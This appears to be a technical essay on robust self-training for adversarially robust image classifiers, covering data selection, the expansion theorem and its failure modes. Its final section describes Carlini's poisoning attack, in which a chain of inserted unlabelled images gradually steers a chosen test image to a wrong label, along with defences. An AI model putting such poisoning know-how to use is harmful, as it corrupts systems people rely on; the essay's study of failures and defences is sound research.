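The paper's best method clusters the unlabelled images by the teacher's representations of them, taken from the layer just before the output. It selects images that are almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres, since these probably lie near the boundary between classes. It then adds some images from elsewhere, because students trained only on boundary images overfit. For one CIFAR-10 set, the best mixture had 40% of its images near the boundary.

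The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with training times in hours in brackets.

| Unlabelled images | None | Random subset | Selected subset | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, subset of 10% | 68.3% (2.6) | 73.0% (3.3) | 75.2% (3.9) | 75.3% (8.4) |
| CIFAR-10, web images, subset of 20% | 49.2% (10.7) | 54.2% (14.3) | 57.8% (14.8) | 58.6% (28.5) |
| CIFAR-10, generated images, subset of 20% | 49.2% (10.7) | 54.2% (14.3) | 57.2% (15.3) | 58.4% (57.1) |

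Using a tenth to a fifth of the images gave nearly the same robustness as using all of them. The selection favoured inputs near the decision boundary, which the confidence thresholds in classical self-training exclude. For robustness, these inputs appear to be worth the additional wrong labels. On SVHN, replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels made almost no difference.

Selecting the images on which the teacher was least confident worked much less well. It reached 54.5% on the CIFAR-10 web images, barely better than random selection. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this method picks out noisy outliers and that neural networks' confidence is unreliable. This agrees with the earlier finding that a network's score margin is a poor measure of its distance from a mistake.

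The savings in time are less impressive than the savings in data. Training on the full set took longer mainly because it ran for two to four times as many steps. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped training on all the web images after the number of steps used for the selected subset, the student reached 57.6%, compared with 57.8% with selection. Selection had a clearer advantage for generated images, at 57.2% compared with 55.9%.

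They also adjusted the diffusion model to generate images near the boundary directly, instead of making a million images and discarding most of them. The total time, including generation, fell from 61.0 hours to 15.7, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 58.4% to 57.4%.

The chest X-ray experiment had only 852 labelled images for training and testing together. Accuracy under attack was 56% with a selected tenth of the unlabelled images, 53% with a random tenth, and 58% with the full set.

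### How the results compare with the expansion theorem

Under Wei and colleagues' conditions, if c exceeds 3 and the true label never changes within B(x), the student's robust error must be lower than the teacher's standard error. In Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, it was far higher. The teacher's standard error was 4.0%, and the student's robust error was 40.5% under AutoAttack.

None of these experiments measured c or ν, but the theorem's bound, 2/(c − 1) · err(t) + 2c/(c − 1) · ν, shows how large ν would have to be to explain the gap. With c just above 3, the bound reaches 40.5% only if ν is at least 12%, and a larger c would require a larger ν. Unless people would give a new label to some version of every eighth image after changes of 8 steps per pixel value, another condition of the theorem must fail. (The comparison is approximate, because the unlabelled images came from a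 slightly different distribution and the teacher's error on them is unknown.)

Some evidence suggests that ν is not negligible. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for how robustness grows with model size, data and image quality, and predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes this limit partly to attacked images that also fool people, so the attack has in effect changed the true label. If ν were 10%, the theorem's bound on robust error would be 25.6% for c = 6 and a teacher error of 4%.

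The expansion assumption may also fail, since Prescott and colleagues' half-space on CIFAR-10 grows by a factor of only 1.41. Training also doesn't come close to the exact minimum the theorem assumes. When Uesato and colleagues added hundreds of thousands of images, their networks had low robust accuracy even on the training images. Increasing the depth from 34 to 106 layers with the same unlabelled data raised accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack from 53.4% to 56.3%, so at least part of the remaining error came from the network and its training.

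## When does robust self-training fail?

On CIFAR-10, unlabelled images made students more robust, but by far less than the expansion theorem would allow. In other circumstances, a student keeps all its teacher's mistakes, adds new ones, or learns a mistake that an attacker has chosen. Testing on a small labelled set reveals only some of these failures.

### A group that the teacher mislabels as a whole

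Suppose two classes are equally common. The positive class consists of a main group with 90% of its inputs and a small group with the other 10%, and no input has a neighbour outside its own group. The teacher labels every input in the small group negative and all other inputs correctly, so its standard error is 5%.

A student that copies this teacher has zero disagreement with the pseudo-labels, and zero inconsistency because the pseudo-label never changes within B(x). It therefore minimises the objective of Wei and colleagues exactly. The true labelling does worse on that objective because it disagrees with the teacher on 5% of inputs. The student therefore keeps all the teacher's mistakes, and its robust error is 5%. Further rounds of self-training change nothing, since the next teacher has the same error.

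The classes are well separated here, and the cluster assumption holds, since it allows a class to have several groups. Only the expansion assumption fails, because the theorem requires the small group's neighbourhood to contain more than 30% of the class. That neighbourhood is just the group itself, so the expansion factor is 1.

More unlabelled data cannot help, because the inputs would be the same if the small group really were negative. If the labelled sample contains nothing from the group, a learner sees the same data in both cases and produces the same student. A student that is perfect in one case is wrong on 5% of inputs in the other, so every learner must fail in at least one. By contrast, if the teacher had labelled even 60% of a well-connected group correctly, a consistent student would have corrected the rest.

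The labelled data is unlikely to miss a large group of inputs but often misses a rare one. A random sample of 50 labels has an 8% chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of all inputs. A random sample of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. Among 100 random test examples, about five come from the 5% group, and the student gets them all wrong on clean inputs, so testing can reveal the problem without an attack. A test set needs about 3,000 random examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the 0.1% group. If the test examples come from the same source as the training labels, and that source leaves the group out, a test set of any size will miss the group.

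### Shortcut features

A teacher's mistakes can also depend on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the labelled data but not in the data the student will be used on. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies when self-training stops the student from relying on such a feature and when it makes the student rely on it more.

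One model of self-training uses a linear classifier whose score is the sum of a signal part and a spurious part. On the unlabelled data, the spurious part is Gaussian noise unrelated to the label. The student starts as a copy of the teacher and relabels the data after every training step, which amounts to minimising the average of e^(−|s|), where s is the score. This loss falls as scores move away from zero, whether or not they have the correct sign.

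Suppose the signal part of an input's score is 3. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 raises the expected loss from 0.050 to 0.081, so training reduces the weight on the spurious feature. If the signal part is 0, however, the same noise pushes the score away from zero in one direction or the other. This lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.52, so training increases the weight on the spurious feature.

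Whether the shortcut grows stronger depends on the mix of signal scores across inputs. With the signal weights held fixed, the noise lowers the average loss if more than about one input in 16 has a signal score of 0 and the others have a score of 3. If the others have a score of 10, one input in 16,000 is enough, because inputs with such large scores barely affect the loss. A student can therefore come to rely more on the shortcut even when its teacher is right and confident on nearly all inputs.

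To exclude this case, Chen and colleagues assume that the signal comes from well-separated groups whose scores spread smoothly, without isolated clumps near zero. They also require a teacher that has low loss on the unlabelled data and does not rely too much on the spurious feature. Self-training then drives the weight on that feature to zero. For a single Gaussian signal feature, they prove that the student reaches the best possible classifier if the teacher's error is below an explicit limit. This limit depends on the scale and variances, and is at most about 0.8%.

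Self-training could improve neural networks even with much worse teachers. Chen and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the class in 95% of the labelled images but was random in the unlabelled ones. The teacher was 82% accurate on the new images, and self-training raised this to 91%. When colour matched the class in 97% of the labelled images, the teacher was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered this to 67%.

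These experiments involved no attack, and robust training would not necessarily remove the shortcut. The inconsistency penalty discourages the use of colour only if B(x) contains recoloured digits, and a change of 8 steps out of 255 cannot turn a red digit green. A fixed teacher makes the problem worse. Uesato and colleagues expect that, with enough unlabelled data, the student becomes a smoothed version of this teacher. It would then make the same predictions on clean inputs and keep the shortcut.

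The source of the test set matters more than its size. The shortcut improves accuracy on images from the labelled source, so testing on them hides the problem. A few dozen labelled images from the new source would be enough to show that accuracy there is near 70%. It would take about 700 for each classifier to show that self-training had lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%, or fewer if both classifiers were tested on the same images.

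### Fitting wrong labels exactly

Neural networks can fit a training set perfectly, including its wrong labels, and still classify new inputs well, which is known as benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can leave them vulnerable to adversarial attack. If a classifier has fitted a wrong label at some training input, an attacker can take any correctly classified input of the same class that is close enough and cause an error by moving it to that point.

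Suppose the data form 1,000 equally common groups, each so tight that an attacker can turn any member into any other, and 1% of the training labels are wrong at random. After 100,000 examples, each group contains one wrong label on average, and about 63% of groups contain at least one. A classifier that fits every label then has a robust error of about 63%, although its standard error can be practically zero. This classifier becomes less robust with more data, and by the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, 990,000 examples are enough to make every group vulnerable with 95% probability.

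A teacher's mistakes are rarely random. If the teacher instead mislabels ten whole groups and is right on the rest, 1% of the pseudo-labels are again wrong, but a student that fits every pseudo-label has a robust error of only 1%, lower than when the errors are random. A consistent student gives each group its majority label, which removes all the random errors but none of the systematic ones.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a version that does not need tight groups. Their theorem covers a region of the input space with N balls whose radius is half the attacker's. If the label noise rate is η and the number of examples exceeds about (8N/η)·log N, divided by the region's probability, every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least a quarter of that probability. N is extremely large for images. Paleka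 and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need 10⁷⁸⁴ examples on MNIST, although networks trained on 50,000 images already show the effect.

The theorem cannot be much improved without further assumptions. For data spread over a sphere in d dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal construct a classifier that fits 1.01^d noisy labels and is still robust, because it is wrong only in tiny spots around the mislabelled inputs. Real networks must therefore be wrong in larger regions than fitting the noisy labels requires. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that these regions extend into parts of the input space that contain no natural images but that an attacker can still reach.

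The location of the wrong labels matters too. Suppose half of all inputs fall in 10 large groups, the other half fall in 10,000 tiny ones, and 100 of 1,000 training labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread at random, nearly every large group contains one, and a student that fits them has a robust error of about 50%. If they are all in tiny groups, the robust error is at most 0.5%. Human mistakes seem closer to the second case. On CIFAR-10, a network that fitted human labels, about 9% of which were wrong, was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate did more harm. The images people mislabelled tended to be unusual.

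### Why adversarial training often tolerates wrong labels

All these results concern students that fit every label, but Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained students tolerated many wrong pseudo-labels. With about half the labels wrong, they still gained 8.0 points from unlabelled data when the errors were random and 6.3 points when the errors came from a weak teacher.

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether training fits the wrong labels, and that depends on the loss. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues failed to fit these labels at all, while training with Zhang and colleagues' robust loss fitted nearly 100% of them, even under attack. The clean-image term in Zhang's loss lets the network memorise the clean images first and then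 make its predictions consistent under perturbation. Mądry's method fits only perturbed images, which makes the gradients too unstable for memorisation. When Dong and colleagues added a clean-image term and gradually phased it out, Mądry's method could memorise random labels too. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation made little difference.

Uesato and colleagues trained on fixed pseudo-labels with a loss like Mądry's, which may partly explain why their student models tolerated wrong labels. Carmon and colleagues adapted Zhang's loss, so their models may have been more likely to memorise wrong labels.

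In an experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, adversarial training partly resisted fitting random labels. They randomised 15% of the MNIST training labels, about 9,000. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training left 997 images unfitted, 994 of which had random labels, but it still fitted about 8,000 of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also left unusual images with correct labels unfitted. This adds to the problem of rare groups, because a few correct labels from such a group can look like noise.

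Correct labels do not fully remove the danger. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that a perturbed image inherits the original's label, even when the perturbation has changed how likely each class is. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can greatly increase adversarial risk even when the true function is robust.

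A tester can detect this failure only by attacking the test set, because the error on clean inputs stays low. Under attack, 100 test examples are easily enough to distinguish a robust error of 50% from one of 5%. Most of the difference would also be visible on unlabelled inputs, as predictions that change under attack. However, the attack must be strong enough to find the regions where the model is wrong, and an attacker who has seen the training data may know where to look.

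### Too few examples or too large a radius

Adversarial training can lower robust accuracy even when every label is correct. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows this for directed attacks, which concentrate on the features that identify the class. Examples are a mask over part of an object, or motion blur on a bird.

In one case of the linear model, the first feature is 6 for the positive class and −6 for the negative class, and 999 other features are standard Gaussian noise. The attacker may change the first feature by up to 4.5. A classifier that uses only this feature is never wrong, even under attack. The learner has 50 labelled examples and chooses the linear classifier with the largest margin between the boundary and the nearest example.

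With so many noise features, some combination of them separates the 50 examples by chance, with a margin of about 4.5. The learner weights the first feature and this combination in proportion to their margins, so ordinary training uses a ratio of 6 to 4.5. Adversarial training has the same effect as moving every example 4.5 towards the boundary. This leaves a margin of 1.5 in the first feature, so the ratio falls to 1.5 to 4.5.

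| Training | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | almost 0 | 2% |
| Adversarial | 2% | 31% |

Clarysse and colleagues prove that, when there are fewer examples than noise features, the robust error rises steadily with the radius used in training. As that radius approaches 6, the first feature loses all its weight and the robust error approaches 50%. Beyond 6, the attack would change the true class, and no classifier could resist it.

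Experiments on images gave similar results. Adversarial training against changes in lighting raised the robust error on photographs of water birds and land birds when there were fewer than 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. Training against motion blur hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. On small subsets of CIFAR-10 with masks of 2 by 2 pixels, contrary to the usual advice, searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training made the result worse.

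Robust self-training would work in the linear model of Clarysse and colleagues. They did not test it, and they doubt that it would solve the problem, because a directed attack weakens every useful feature. The ordinary teacher in the example makes almost no errors on clean inputs, so almost all its pseudo-labels are correct. With well over 2,000 examples in total, twice the number of noise features, a combination of noise features is unlikely to separate them all. Any weight on those features then reduces the smallest margin, so adversarial training uses only the first feature and the student's robust error is zero. On photographs, a teacher trained on 20 images may be much less accurate, in which case this argument would not apply.

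A labelled test set of 50 examples would detect the harm in the linear example if the tester attacked those examples and also tested an ordinary classifier for comparison. About 15 of the 50 would fail after adversarial training, compared with one after ordinary training. But holding back 50 labels is a large sacrifice for a learner that has only 50 to train on, and unlabelled inputs cannot replace them. In the lighting experiment, inconsistency fell slightly as the training radius grew, while standard error rose by more, so a tester who measured only inconsistency would have concluded that training had helped.

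### Unlabelled data from an attacker

Anyone can put images on the web, so an attacker may supply some of the unlabelled data. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker needs very few images to make a classifier give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label. The attack inserts a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from an image of the chosen class to the target image. During training, the classifier spreads the label from each image to the next, the same way it spreads correct labels through a class.

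Across three data sets and three leading methods, the poisoning attack succeeded in 67% of trials when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled data (about 50 images on CIFAR-10), and in 91% at 0.5%. These trials assumed that the attacker knew at least one labelled training example. Without that knowledge, poisoning 1% of the data made the classifier mislabel the target in every attempt, and it assigned the attacker's chosen label in about half of them. More accurate training methods were easier to poison, and the attack rarely succeeded against older methods with an accuracy of about 60%. Carlini suggests that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the poisoned examples.

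The attack breaks the assumption that unlabelled inputs are random draws from the data distribution, and it connects two classes that are separate in natural data. Yet it barely affects the expansion theorem's bound, which limits average error but not the error on a single input that an attacker has selected. Poisoning 0.1% of the inputs raises the separation failure ν by at most 0.1 percentage points, which adds at most 0.24 points to the bound if c remains 6.

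The attack relies on pseudo-labels that change during training, as in the variants of robust self-training where the classifier generates its own targets. A fixed teacher learns only from labelled data, so poisoned inputs cannot alter its pseudo-labels, but these inputs can still distort the student's training. In the Gaussian model, where the student is a plain average, a single input with enormous feature values can determine the student's direction. With images, limits on pixel values prevent such an extreme effect.

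Carlini tested two defences that find and remove poisoned inputs. One monitors how predictions change during training. The paper reports that this defence separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly, but describes the defences as only a partial remedy. Monitoring can detect the inserted images because they acquire their label one after another. Discarding uncertain inputs is less promising, since the classifier becomes confident about each poisoned image in turn. *C-Score* (2026) makes the more general point that confidence can become an unreliable guide to pseudo-label quality when the unlabelled data come from another distribution.

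Recent guarantees for contaminated data do not fill the gap. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker replace a share η of the labelled examples with anything. Its learner still has standard error at most η + τ for any family of finite VC dimension, and it runs efficiently if it can call a procedure that finds the best-fitting classifier. Earlier efficient methods guaranteed only 2η + τ.

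The improvement comes from randomising the answers. Suppose two labellings differ on 2% of inputs, and an attacker who controls 1% of the data makes both fit equally well. Choosing either one risks an error of 2%, while tossing a coin for each disputed input gives an error of 1% whichever labelling is correct.

But the learner of Klivans and colleagues also needs a clean sample of unlabelled inputs, which Carlini's attacker prevents it from getting. Its guarantee doesn't cover robust error either. Even with a clean sample, treating the teacher's mistakes as part of the contamination would give a bound of at least the teacher's error plus the poisoned share, so the guarantee would not show that the student corrects any of those mistakes.

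Two papers from 2025 relax the assumption that data are drawn at random, though not for self-training. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* considers an adversary who adds data to a supervised learner's training sample. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* studies a learner that receives examples one at a time, some of them from an attacker but all correctly labelled in the basic setting. The second paper recovers error guarantees similar to those for purely random data. Self-training lacks the protection of correct labels, because nobody supplies them for the inserted inputs.

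Even a large labelled test set would almost certainly miss the attack. In Carlini's experiments, the poisoned classifiers were as accurate as clean ones, and the only input sure to reveal the poisoning was the one the attacker had chosen.
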